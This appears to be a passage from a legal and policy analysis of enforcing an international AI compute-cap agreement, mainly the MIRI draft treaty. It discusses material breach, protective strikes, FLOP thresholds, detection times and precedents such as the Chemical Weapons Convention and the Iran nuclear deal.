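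The executive council would review each action afterwards and could call for sanctions against a party that had misused the article. As with inspections, its consensus rule would apparently let the United States or China block a finding against itself. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), has a stronger review, by a 15-member council that would decide by majority and report to a conference of all the parties.

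Scher and colleagues also cite precedents, but these do not show that Article XII would be lawful. One is the Security Council's power to use force, which belongs to the Council and not to individual states. Another is Operation Desert Fox, which Britain defended by claiming that the Council had already authorised it. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, so neither has defended it legally. Both claimed self-defence for their June 2025 strikes on Iran, and many other governments rejected the claim. The drafters admit in the earlier version that they are "not well-versed in international law", and they expect experts to review the text.

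### Whether parties can consent in advance

The best legal argument for Article XII is that the parties would have agreed to it. A state can lawfully invite foreign troops onto its territory, as Mali invited France in 2013, and force used at a government's request does not violate Article 2(4). State A would have consented when it joined the treaty.

Some treaties contain consent of this kind. The African Union's founding act gives the union a right to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But the assembly of the member states makes that decision, while the MIRI draft would let a single party decide. A 1960 treaty on Cyprus comes closer to the draft, because it reserved to Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to "take action" to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey relied on it when it invaded in 1974, and the Security Council demanded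 an end to foreign military intervention the same day. Lawyers still disagree about whether "action" included force.

Advance consent is least convincing as a legal basis for a strike if State A's government objects at the time, as it almost certainly would. Many lawyers think that consent must still exist when the force is used. State A might violate the treaty by withdrawing its consent, but State B's remedy would be a claim for breach or a countermeasure, neither of which permits bombing.

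The ban on force is also widely regarded as peremptory, meaning that states cannot contract out of it. The International Law Commission used it as an example of such a rule in 1966, although some lawyers think that only the ban on aggression qualifies. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory rule when it is concluded is void, and Article 44 does not allow the parties to keep the rest by removing the conflicting clause. If Article XII conflicted with the ban, the whole agreement would therefore be void, including the compute cap.

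Judges would probably try to avoid that result by reading Article XII as permitting only what the law of self-defence already allows. The agreement would survive, but the article would give State B no additional right to strike. The article's milder measures are much safer legally. State A can validly agree that other parties may seize chips passing through their ports, and a promise not to retaliate against lawful measures raises no legal difficulty.

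Article 103 of the Charter would limit even that promise, because a member state's Charter duties prevail over conflicting duties under any other treaty. If the Security Council ordered sanctions against State B for bombing the data centre, the other parties would have to impose them, despite having promised not to.

### Strikes on states that never joined

The argument from consent fails for a state that never joined, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty cannot create obligations for a state without its consent. If State E stayed outside the agreement and trained a system with 10^25 FLOP, it would not have breached it, and an agreement among twelve other states could not remove State E's protection under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. The same would be true of a state that had lawfully withdrawn, though the draft would keep it subject to Protective Actions.

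Scher and colleagues answer that the danger would extend beyond State E. They compare the creation of a single superintelligence outside the agreement to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". If they are right, the case for stopping State E is very strong, and a government that believed them might well act regardless of the law. But a state cannot plead necessity to excuse violating a peremptory rule. The government would therefore have to rely on self-defence, even though State E would not be attacking anyone.

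The Security Council could authorise action against State E, because all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. If the United States and China both wanted this, they would need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia.

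## Which violations of a compute cap would be material

Unless the Security Council acts, State B's strongest lawful responses to cheating are suspension and countermeasures. The response it can justify depends on which rule State A broke. The MIRI draft has many rules, from a ban on superintelligence to a deadline for updating a list of chips.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

Under the draft, nobody has to report a new training run below 10^22 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a party must report the run before it starts, supply the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP, and use only methods on an approved list. Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft prohibits the run unless the agreement's technical body grants an exception, for example to develop medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

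The two published versions have different approval rules. In the earlier one, *Article IV* on the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, an international agency has 30 days to respond to a report, and its silence counts as approval unless it asks for more time. In the later version, inspectors from the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either country can refuse. A party that trains in secret under the later version therefore denies both governments their veto.

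The draft agreement sets a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of a finished model (post-training). Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, and those copies can't be recalled, so the draft limits the compute used to train them further.

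The draft also requires each party to ensure that any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents is in a declared facility that is open to monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, work together or have connections between machines that total more than 25 gigabits per second. The threshold of 16 is twice the number that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes as clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues accept that the threshold may have to fall to eight. Each party submits a register of its clusters within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and updates it at least every 90 days.

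Before the MIRI draft, Miotti and Wasil (2023) also proposed graded limits in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, with a Moratorium Threshold and a Danger Threshold that a future organisation would update. The MIRI team calls its own numbers best guesses.

### Which rules are essential

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement's main aim is to lower the risk that superintelligence wipes out humanity, and to do so "stably and verifiably". The word "verifiably" would help State B, because State A could describe inspections as a convenience if the purpose were only to reduce the risk. A summary is not treaty text, but the draft's preamble similarly recognises that the agreement's stability depends on the parties' ability to verify compliance.

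A lawyer can apply the same test as in the warhead treaty and ask what would happen without each rule. Without the cap, the agreement clearly could not achieve its purpose. Without the post-training limit, a state could keep training a model that had already used more than 10^24 FLOP. The restrictions on research are also essential, because better methods would let a state train increasingly capable models with runs below the cap. The rules on clusters, registers and inspections let other parties learn whether anyone is breaking the rest.

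Violations of the approval rule for medium-sized runs are harder to classify. The agreement would permit many of these runs, and Scher and colleagues say that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless. State A could therefore call an unreported run a paperwork failure. But the range extends to just below the cap, and the technical body would use what it learns from these runs to decide whether the cap is still low enough. State B probably has the better argument that the breach is material, at least for runs near the top of the range.

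Some rules are plainly not essential. Parties must "aim to avoid" keeping AI chips alongside ordinary computers, but Scher and colleagues concede that this separation is not strictly necessary. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with international flights, but the agreement would survive if one site took 15 hours to reach.

Article I of the draft, headed "Primary Purpose", also requires each party to carry out all the agreement's other obligations, which could undo these distinctions. State B could argue that a late register therefore violates the article that sets out the treaty's purpose. A tribunal would probably reject that reading because it would make every violation material, and the definition in Article 60(3) would no longer separate material breaches from other breaches.

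### How long a prohibited run takes

The time State A needs to reach the cap depends on how many chips it has and how hard they work:

seconds = FLOP ÷ (chips × 9.9 × 10^14 × utilisation)

The H100's rated 16-bit speed is 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. By this formula, 1,000 chips at full utilisation would take about 1.01 million seconds, or just under 12 days, to reach 10^24 FLOP.

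| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP at full use | At 50% use |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 130 | 90 days | 180 days |
| 260 | 45 days | 90 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 23 days |
| 1,950 | 6 days | 12 days |
| 3,900 | 3 days | 6 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 56 hours |

Under the draft, State A has five days to clarify a concern and, if the executive council then calls an inspection, 24 hours to grant access. About 1,950 chips at full use, or 3,900 at half, could finish a prohibited run in those six days. Six days is optimistic, because the United States and China must first agree to the inspection and the draft sets no deadline for their decision. State A's 4,000 chips would need a little under three days at full use and a little under six at half, so the run could finish before inspectors arrived even if State B complained on the day it began.

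The Vienna Convention's procedure is much slower. During the three months' notice it normally requires, about 130 chips could finish the run at full use, or 260 at half use. If State A objected and State B waited 12 months for conciliation to begin, 32 chips would be enough at full use, or 64 at half use. The draft also requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal.

State B therefore has little chance of stopping a run that has already started. Its best chance is to find the chips beforehand, which is difficult. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), satellites reliably detect data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster of that size could pass the cap in little more than a day. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less compute, the search for hidden chips is the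 first part of enforcement to fail.

Sales records help but leave gaps. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. State A's 4,000 chips would be 0.02% of the total. Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips from the factory rather than relying on a search for secret buildings. The cluster rule and the register are therefore about as important as the cap itself, because most of its enforcement depends on them.

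The formula also shows a gap in the draft. Sixteen chips need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a small unmonitored cluster is a poor way to break the main cap. But the same chips can reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days at full use, or 146 days at half use. The draft forbids using such chips for prohibited training but leaves them unmonitored.

### Errors in the count

Engineers can store a model's numbers in 16 bits each or, less precisely, in eight. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The draft counts a run's FLOP as its total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit run at 50% utilisation counts the same as a 16-bit run at full utilisation. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation when they estimate that 16 chips need two years, so the full-utilisation column in the table is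 realistic for some runs.

State B's estimate of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP also depends on its assumption that State A's chips used 16-bit numbers. If they used 8-bit numbers, the total doubles to 6.8 × 10^24, and State A would have broken the cap if only 15% of the operations went into one system, instead of 29%. Satellite images and electricity records do not show which format the chips used.

An honest company could also miscount. Chips fail during long runs, and engineers go back to the last saved copy and repeat the lost work. A company that planned a run of 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP and repeated 7% of it would finish at 1.05 × 10^24, or 5% over the cap. The draft counts large searches for the best training settings as training, but does not specify whether a company must add the compute from a dozen trial runs to that of the final run.

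Outsiders could hardly prove such a small excess. If inspectors knew the number of chips and the duration but could only narrow utilisation to between 45% and 55%, their estimate could be wrong by 10% either way. To be more precise, they would need the company's own logs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes computing resources as measurable through properties such as operations per second, memory and the connections between machines. Inspectors could use these properties to work out what a group of chips can do, but not how much of the chips' work went into one model.

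Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for the cap, because a numerical limit avoids disputes over vaguer wording. The treaty's clear limit did not prevent the dispute over seismic estimates, but the two governments had anticipated small errors and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Either side could still ask for consultations about such a breach. The MIRI draft contains no similar allowance.

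### Whether a run above the cap brings an advantage

State A might gain very little by breaking the cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24. If State A used 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP with 2025 methods, the resulting model would probably be no better than ones it could download for free. State B's generals would then have no reason to call the violation militarily significant. Scher and colleagues also set the cap below the level they considered dangerous, partly to leave a margin.

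The margin shrinks as methods improve. If the historical trend of a threefold gain each year continued for three years, a run the size of State A's would then match a run of about 9 × 10^25 FLOP using today's methods. If danger begins at 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP would reach that point in a little over four years on the same trend, unless the cap were lowered. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

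State B should therefore find out how State A trained the model as well as how much computation it used. An oversized run with familiar methods might matter less than a smaller run with a secret improvement, and the improvement would also violate the research restrictions. The starting point matters too, because adding 2 × 10^23 FLOP of post-training to an existing model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP might produce a more capable system than a new run of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, while using much less computation.

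The American test of effective verification compares the time State B needs to detect and respond to a violation with the time State A needs to gain an advantage from it. Suppose State B would take six months to find a hidden cluster of 4,000 chips and two more to respond, or about 240 days in total. If a dangerous system needed 10^26 FLOP, State A would take about 290 days with the chips in full use and 585 days at half use, so State B would have time to act. If the system needed 10^25 FLOP, State A would finish in 29 days at full use or 58 at half, long before State B could respond. If the compute required fell threefold each year, the 10^26 requirement would drop to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, which would take State A 32 days at full use.

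State A would still have to turn a trained model into a weapon, a cyberattack or an economic lead, which might give State B more time. Scher and colleagues don't want to rely on that time, and argue that governments must stop a dangerous system before anyone trains it, because afterwards they would also have to control its use. Their argument is strongest for the systems they fear most. A modest run with old methods leaves State B more time, and a finding that the run was militarily significant would need other evidence.

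### The presumption about superintelligence

Both versions of the draft presume that unauthorised AI development beyond the limits in Article IV aims at superintelligence, which Article I prohibits a party from even seeking to develop. Together, these provisions could make an oversized training run a violation of the agreement's central ban, without any evidence of what State A wanted to build.

The case for this rule is that governments can hide their intentions more easily than their chips. Scher and colleagues also point out that nobody can confidently predict a new AI system's capabilities before it is trained. If State B had to prove that State A intended to build a superintelligence, State A could answer every accusation by claiming that it wanted better translation software.

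The objection to this presumption is that the size of a run is very weak evidence of its purpose. Dozens of models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. None was a superintelligence, and the draft lets people keep using them. The presumption would also cover a company that exceeded the cap by repeating work after its chips failed. The draft does not specify whether State A may rebut the presumption with its records. If it cannot, a counting error would legally be treated as an attempt to build a machine capable of destroying humanity.

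The presumption could also discourage governments from making the reports of oversized runs that Article IV requires, because those reports would be evidence for the much graver charge.

The scope of the presumption is also unclear. The "limits" in Article IV may mean only the two prohibitions, at 10^24 and 10^23, or they may include the duty to get approval above 10^22. On the second interpretation, an unapproved run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP, one-fiftieth of the cap, would count as an attempt at superintelligence.

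The presumption's effect on a finding of material breach depends on how a tribunal reads Article 60(3). If the tribunal asks only whether State A violated an essential provision, the presumption lets State B establish a violation of Article I. If it asks whether the breach defeats the treaty's purpose, as in the Croatian case, the presumption adds little, because an assumption about State A's aims does not show whether the agreement can still work.

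### Six violations graded

The table applies both of those readings and the military test to six violations by State A. It leaves out the presumption and assumes that State B can prove each breach.

| What State A has done | An essential provision is enough | The breach must defeat the treaty's purpose | Militarily significant? | What State B may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained a system with 10^25 FLOP | Material | Probably material | Probably, if it used improved methods | Suspend the cap or take countermeasures |
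| Exceeded the cap by 5% through miscounting | Material | Not material | No | Ask for a correction, with small countermeasures if State A refuses |
| Trained a system with 5 × 10^23 FLOP without reporting it | Probably material | Not material, if it happened once | Rarely | Demand the code, data and model, and take countermeasures if State A refuses |
| Hidden a cluster of 4,000 chips | Material | Depends on whether State A opens the site | Possibly, because a run takes days | Take countermeasures, and suspend if the site stays closed |
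| Submitted its chip register ten days late | Disputed | Not material | No | Protest, with very small countermeasures if State A keeps delaying |
| Refused an approved inspection | Material | Probably material, if the refusal lasts | Impossible to judge from outside | Take countermeasures, and suspend if the refusal lasts |

The run of 10^25 FLOP is harder to reverse than 500 extra warheads. Inspectors can watch a state dismantle a warhead, but State A could delete the model in front of them and keep a copy elsewhere. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on a one-terabyte drive that an engineer could carry out in a pocket. Because the breach is hard to reverse, it is more likely to defeat the treaty's purpose. State A's best response would be to open its logs and put its chips under monitoring, so that the cap could at least control future runs.

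The literal reading suits a numerical limit poorly. Under it, State B could claim a right to suspend the cap and train systems of any size because State A's engineers had miscounted and exceeded the limit by 5%. The other ten parties would be unlikely to agree, especially if State A had found and reported the error.

For the unreported run, State B should ask whether the technical body would have approved it. If State A used only listed methods and hands over the model when asked, the violation has done little damage to the agreement. A series of unreported runs is much worse, because the technical body would no longer know how capable a model trained below the cap could become. At full use, 1,000 chips can complete a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP in six days, so State A could complete about 15 such runs between two quarterly registers.

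The hidden cluster is the violation State B can already come close to proving. The draft requires each party to "ensure" that its clusters are in declared facilities, so State A could not easily avoid responsibility by showing that a company had hidden the chips from its officials. It might, however, argue that it had not "permitted" a training run it knew nothing about. Splitting the 4,000 chips into 250 groups of 16 would not help State A either, since the draft forbids parties to break up clusters to avoid the rule. Under the stricter reading, State A could still save the treaty by declaring the site and letting inspectors examine the chips and logs.

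Whether the late register is a material breach depends on how much of Article V counts as one provision. If the duty to keep a register is essential but its deadline is a detail, a ten-day delay is not material. State B cannot simply delay its own register in return, because it owes the register to all the parties through the technical body, and the delay would wrong ten states that had done nothing. A small delay in something it owes only to State A would be safer.

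Before accusing State A of refusing an inspection, State B has to check that State A was obliged to accept it. The United States and China must both have approved the inspection, and State A need not accept more than 20 a year. State A also has a say in who the inspectors are, which it could abuse by rejecting every candidate. The rules are stricter at a declared site, because monitoring there is continuous. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance about what the chips are doing, State A must switch them off, and keeping them running would be a further breach.

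These violations would often occur together. A government that hides a cluster is likely to refuse an inspection of it, and the refusal makes it harder to believe that the chips were only serving customers. State B has a stronger case if it relies on both breaches than if it argues about how many FLOP a training run it cannot see used.

### Comparison with the IAEA's significant quantity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, uses a "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material should worry it. This is roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear bomb. The threshold is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses during manufacture. Critics think they are too high, and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki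 contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

The significant quantity sets how much diverted material inspectors should be able to detect. A state breaks its safeguards agreement by diverting even one gram of plutonium from declared peaceful use. The significant quantity is therefore closer to the military test than to the cap of 10^24, below which a run can be lawful.

The IAEA's figures also depend on how much material a bomb needs, which has changed little in decades. The computation needed for a dangerous AI system is unknown and probably falling. The computation needed for a given level of AI has fallen by two-thirds a year. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell that fast, the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms would have to drop to 2.7 after one year and 0.9 after two.

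The agency sets a detection deadline for each amount based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a bomb. It generally aims to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for material that needs more processing. A similar limit for chips would be the number that could finish a prohibited run before anyone noticed. With a one-month deadline, that is about 390 chips at full use or 780 at half use. The draft's threshold of 16 chips is far stricter and would give inspectors two years to detect a run at full use.

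Nuclear inspectors also face measurement errors that grow with the size of a plant. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Compute accounting has the same weakness, because it relies on a data centre's register of its chips' work. Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents in declared facilities and can account for 99% of their time. The remaining 1% equals 10,000 chips running continuously, enough to pass the cap every 28 hours.

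That comparison overstates the danger, because training needs linked chips working at the same time, and scattered idle moments are hard to combine. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into blocks of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each block and slow ones between blocks. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. If a country arranged its chips this way, an unexplained 1% would be much less alarming.

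The IAEA has not judged breaches by quantity alone. In 2003 its director general reported that the amount of undeclared nuclear material in Iran was not large, but expressed concern about how many times Iran had failed to report material and activities. The agency's board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. Politics probably influenced both decisions, but Iran had concealed its programme for nearly two decades, whereas South Korea had come forward and was cooperating with inspectors.

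## Writing the breach threshold into a compute agreement

The IAEA's board could treat Iran and South Korea differently because no rule fixed how bad a failure had to be before it counted as non-compliance. The drafters of a compute agreement could leave the same freedom to whoever runs it, or decide beforehand which breaches are serious and what follows from them. Article 60(4) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets them set these terms, because the convention's default rules on material breach do not affect "any provision in the treaty applicable in the event of a breach".

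### Why the default rules fit badly

Governments doubted the default definition from the start. In 1967, Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) warned at the UN that it would often be difficult to determine whether a breach was "material", according to records published by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO).

A compute cap makes the problem worse. A 5% overrun can be material on one reading and trivial on another, and a court is unlikely to settle which is right. A prohibited training run takes far less time than the usual three months' notice of suspension. The default remedy is also awkward because it lets State B suspend the cap it wants everyone to keep.

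The parties can change all of these default rules by agreement, but they should also specify whether their rules replace the defaults or add to them. If they don't, State B could lose its case under the agreement's procedure and then claim a right to suspend under Article 60 anyway. A court might well allow this, since judges do not readily assume that states gave up a general right without mentioning it. But if the parties replace the defaults completely and the agreement's procedure stalls, State B may have no remedy left except withdrawal.

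Neither version of the MIRI draft defines a serious breach, nor does the 2023 treaty text by Miotti and Wasil. Technical papers often treat the question as outside their scope. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, distinguish an agreement's rules, the institutions that penalise violations and the mechanisms that detect them, but study only the detection mechanisms.

### A number or a standard

A drafter could define any training run above 10^25 FLOP as a serious breach, which would leave the parties only the facts to argue about. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals, finds that most already rely on a threshold of training compute. It also finds disagreement over whether to count only the first long training run or to include later training and the computation used to run the finished model.

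The definition of a FLOP matters as well. Miotti and Wasil set their main limit at 10^24 FLOP, the same figure as the MIRI draft, but define a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now train mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so their 2023 text, read literally, would count very little of a modern training run. A tribunal would probably find a sensible conversion, but State A could dispute it for months.

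A fixed threshold also lets a state cheat by staying just below it. The MIRI draft limits each post-training run to 10^23 FLOP, requires no report of runs below 10^22, and does not clearly require anyone to add up successive runs on the same model. State A could put an existing model through 100 runs of 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP each. The total would be almost ten times the post-training limit, and State A could claim that it had nothing to report. The agreement could close this gap by counting all the compute used to train a model, including the compute used to train any earlier model it was built from.

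Copying between models is harder to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer could train a "teacher" model above a threshold, never release it, and use it to train a smaller model that stays below it. The MIRI draft would prohibit training the teacher, but inspectors who saw only the smaller model might find nothing wrong. The paper also concludes that controls tied only to training compute need continuous adjustment, and that governments must eventually add tests of what the systems can do.

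A general standard, such as "a breach that seriously damages the agreement's purpose", would cover the hundred small runs and would not become outdated as training methods improve. But somebody has to decide what counts as serious damage, and the accused state's allies will not want to decide quickly.

### "Serious damage" and Syria's chemical weapons

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains a standard of this kind, with three responses to a breach. If the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, asks a party to correct a problem and the party misses the deadline, the Conference of all the parties may restrict its rights under the convention. If prohibited activities may cause "serious damage to the object and purpose" of the convention, the Conference may recommend collective measures, such as trade restrictions. In cases of "particular gravity", it must take the matter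 to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

The convention defines neither phrase. But the Conference can act by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus, so no single state has a veto. It can also act when damage "may result", before the harm is complete, so its test is easier to meet than the one the tribunal applied to Croatia and Slovenia.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. In 2016 investigators working for the UN and the convention's inspectorate concluded that Syrian forces had used chlorine in 2014 and 2015. Russia and China vetoed Security Council sanctions in February 2017. In 2018 the Conference voted to let the inspectorate identify who was responsible for attacks, and in April 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March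 2017.

The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office, by 87 votes to 15. In November 2023 the Conference found that Syria had seriously damaged the convention's object and purpose, and recommended that other parties stop supplying it with certain chemicals and equipment. The vote was 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions.

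More than nine years had passed since the first of those chlorine attacks. Syria and Russia disputed the facts, and the Conference first had to create a body that could establish them. The vague wording was probably not the main cause of the delay, since nobody could seriously argue that gassing civilians did not damage the convention's purpose. But Article XII also set no deadline for the Conference to consider the question. A compute agreement with a similar standard would need investigators from the beginning and a deadline for the decision.

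### One threshold or several

Article XI of the MIRI draft partly follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it does not grade responses by severity as the convention does. Once the executive council finds "a violation of the Agreement", it may require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The same list applies to a late register, a secret training run of 10^25 FLOP, and an official revealing a whistleblower's identity, which the draft treats as a violation. The council could not properly recommend an air strike over such a disclosure, because Article XII limits Protective Actions to stopping superintelligence, but nothing in Article XI guides it towards a milder response.

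The convention gives its Conference the power to recommend sanctions. Scher and colleagues attribute that power to the Executive Council, but the Conference is much larger, so many more states have to agree that the damage is serious.

With a single threshold, drafters have to choose between punishing accidents and ignoring moderate cheating. Several tiers avoid this, and the lowest can apply before anyone has proved a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists escalating responses to ambiguous evidence, from requests for clarification and focused investigations to more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of a computing cluster and partial penalties. If State A had agreed to such steps in the treaty, State B could request them on the basis of its ambiguous evidence, whereas a countermeasure requires an actual breach. If State A were innocent, a week's pause would lose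 it some customers but do much less harm than an embargo.

Every extra tier adds a boundary that a state can gradually approach and a new dispute about which side of it a violation falls on.

### Automatic or discretionary consequences

Parties cannot vote to block consequences that follow automatically. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that chips could deactivate themselves once they reach a FLOP limit, and that violators could lose computing licences or face trade restrictions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a stronger version in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them. He does not assume that anyone will build this, and without it he expects a great power to comply mainly because a violation would damage its reputation.

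Automatic penalties can punish accidents too harshly. If any run above the cap barred a state from importing chips for a year, the company that went 5% over because its chips failed would bring the same penalty on its country as a secret run ten times the size of the cap would. Its government would then have a strong reason to hide the mistake. If reputation is the main deterrent, labeling careless engineers as serious violators also makes the label less damaging to deliberate cheats.

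The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran combined the two approaches. A single government could choose whether to complain, but once it did, the penalty followed unless the Security Council voted to stop it.

### "Significant non-performance" and the return of sanctions on Iran

The deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It was a political commitment, not a treaty, but the Security Council put its enforcement rule into resolution 2231. A participant that believed there was "significant non-performance" could notify the Council after a dispute procedure that could take as little as 35 days. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. If it did not, the old UN sanctions came back.

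Russia or China could normally veto sanctions on Iran, but under resolution 2231 any permanent member could veto continued sanctions relief. Neither the deal nor the resolution defined "significant non-performance", and a state needed only to believe it had occurred to bring a complaint.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the next year. In August 2020 the US government tried to restore UN sanctions, arguing that resolution 2231 still named the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members objected. The Trump administration declared the sanctions restored, almost no other government agreed, and the Biden administration dropped the claim in 2021.

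By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%, and held more than 40 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. It restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. Britain, France and Germany offered to postpone any return of sanctions if Iran resumed talks, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its most highly enriched uranium. On 28 August they notified the Council. On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief received four votes, five short of the number it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed a week later, also with four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

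Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid. They argued that the three European governments had not completed the deal's dispute procedure and had broken the deal themselves, partly by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in October 2023. Iran also claimed that the deal entitled it to reduce its own compliance after the American withdrawal. The Europeans answered that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020, had never left the deal, and had given Iran years to return to its limits. In October 2025 Iran, Russia and China declared that resolution 2231 and all its provisions had expired.

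The Europeans had the better argument on the wording, because the resolution required only that a participant believe there was significant non-performance. Their weak point was the gap of more than five years between the dispute procedure and the notice. The disagreement was much more about who could complain and whether they had taken the earlier steps than about whether enrichment to 60% was significant. Drafters of a compute agreement should therefore define who may complain, and how long a complaint stays valid, as carefully as they define the breach.

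The reversed vote worked as its designers intended, since Russia and China could not protect Iran in the Council. But it brought back all the old sanctions at once, and the Europeans could not restore only some of them first. Iran then said that an inspection arrangement it had reached with the IAEA earlier in September no longer applied.

### Time to repair

A repair period protects a state that has made an honest mistake and sets how long the others have to wait. Croatia ended its arbitration agreement with Slovenia eight days after the scandal broke, and the tribunal later gave weight to repairs that took most of a year. With a written deadline, both governments would have known how much time was allowed for repairs.

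The right length for the repair period depends on the breach. State A could correct a late register in days, but bringing 4,000 hidden chips under monitoring might take weeks, and nobody can reliably recall a copied model. The chips also have to stop during the repair period, because in the 90 days that Syria received, 4,000 chips at half use could perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 15 times the cap.

State A should not get the same period to correct the same kind of breach twice. Otherwise it could hide a cluster until someone found it, declare it within the deadline and start building another.

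### Who decides

In the later version of the MIRI draft, the executive council's two initial members, the United States and China, must agree on any finding. An accused member does not have to abstain, so if inspectors discovered 4,000 undeclared chips in the United States, the United States could block a finding of violation by voting against it. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including a decision that chips must stay off because nobody can verify how they are being used.

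Other parties, such as State A, would have no such veto, but either country could use its own to prevent a finding against a close ally.

A deadlock would block milder responses, such as extra monitoring or a call for sanctions, but not Protective Actions, which the council reviews only afterwards. China could therefore fail to get a finding against the United States and still claim that the agreement allowed it to sabotage the data centre, so a veto in the council could make a dangerous response more likely.

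Scher and colleagues defend the small council as reflecting geopolitical realities and expect that it may grow. Washington and Beijing might well refuse anything else. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow also operated for decades with commissions that either side could block, but those treaties had no provision meant to authorise strikes when the commission failed.

In a council of two, the accused can block any complaint that needs both votes. The reversed vote from the Iran deal would instead let the accuser decide alone. If a complaint took effect unless both members voted to stop it, China could shut down American data centres on its own word, and the United States could do the same to China.

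The earlier version, on the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has a council of 15. The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats, and a conference of all the parties elects the other ten. The council decides by majority, so no state could block a finding alone. The text does not specify whether this is a majority of all 15 members or of those present. With a quorum of ten, six votes might be enough to find a nuclear power in violation and recommend military action against its data centres. The accused government would probably ignore such a finding, and others might hesitate to act on it.

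Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty creates no body that can make a finding of breach. Parties in dispute must consult and seek a peaceful settlement. Parties must also report suspected dangerous development to the Security Council and negotiate in good faith to create an agency that would enforce the treaty. Until that agency existed, the default rules in Article 60 would govern a breach.

| Text | What triggers a response | Who decides | Can the accused state block it? |
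|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | "Serious damage", for collective measures | All the parties, by two-thirds if consensus fails | No |
| Iran nuclear deal | "Significant non-performance" | One participant, unless the Security Council continues the relief | Iran could not |
| MIRI draft, later version | Any violation | The United States and China together | Yes, if it is one of the two |
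| MIRI draft, book-site version | Any violation | A majority of a 15-member council | Not alone |
| Miotti and Wasil | Not defined | The parties, by negotiation | Yes, by refusing to settle |

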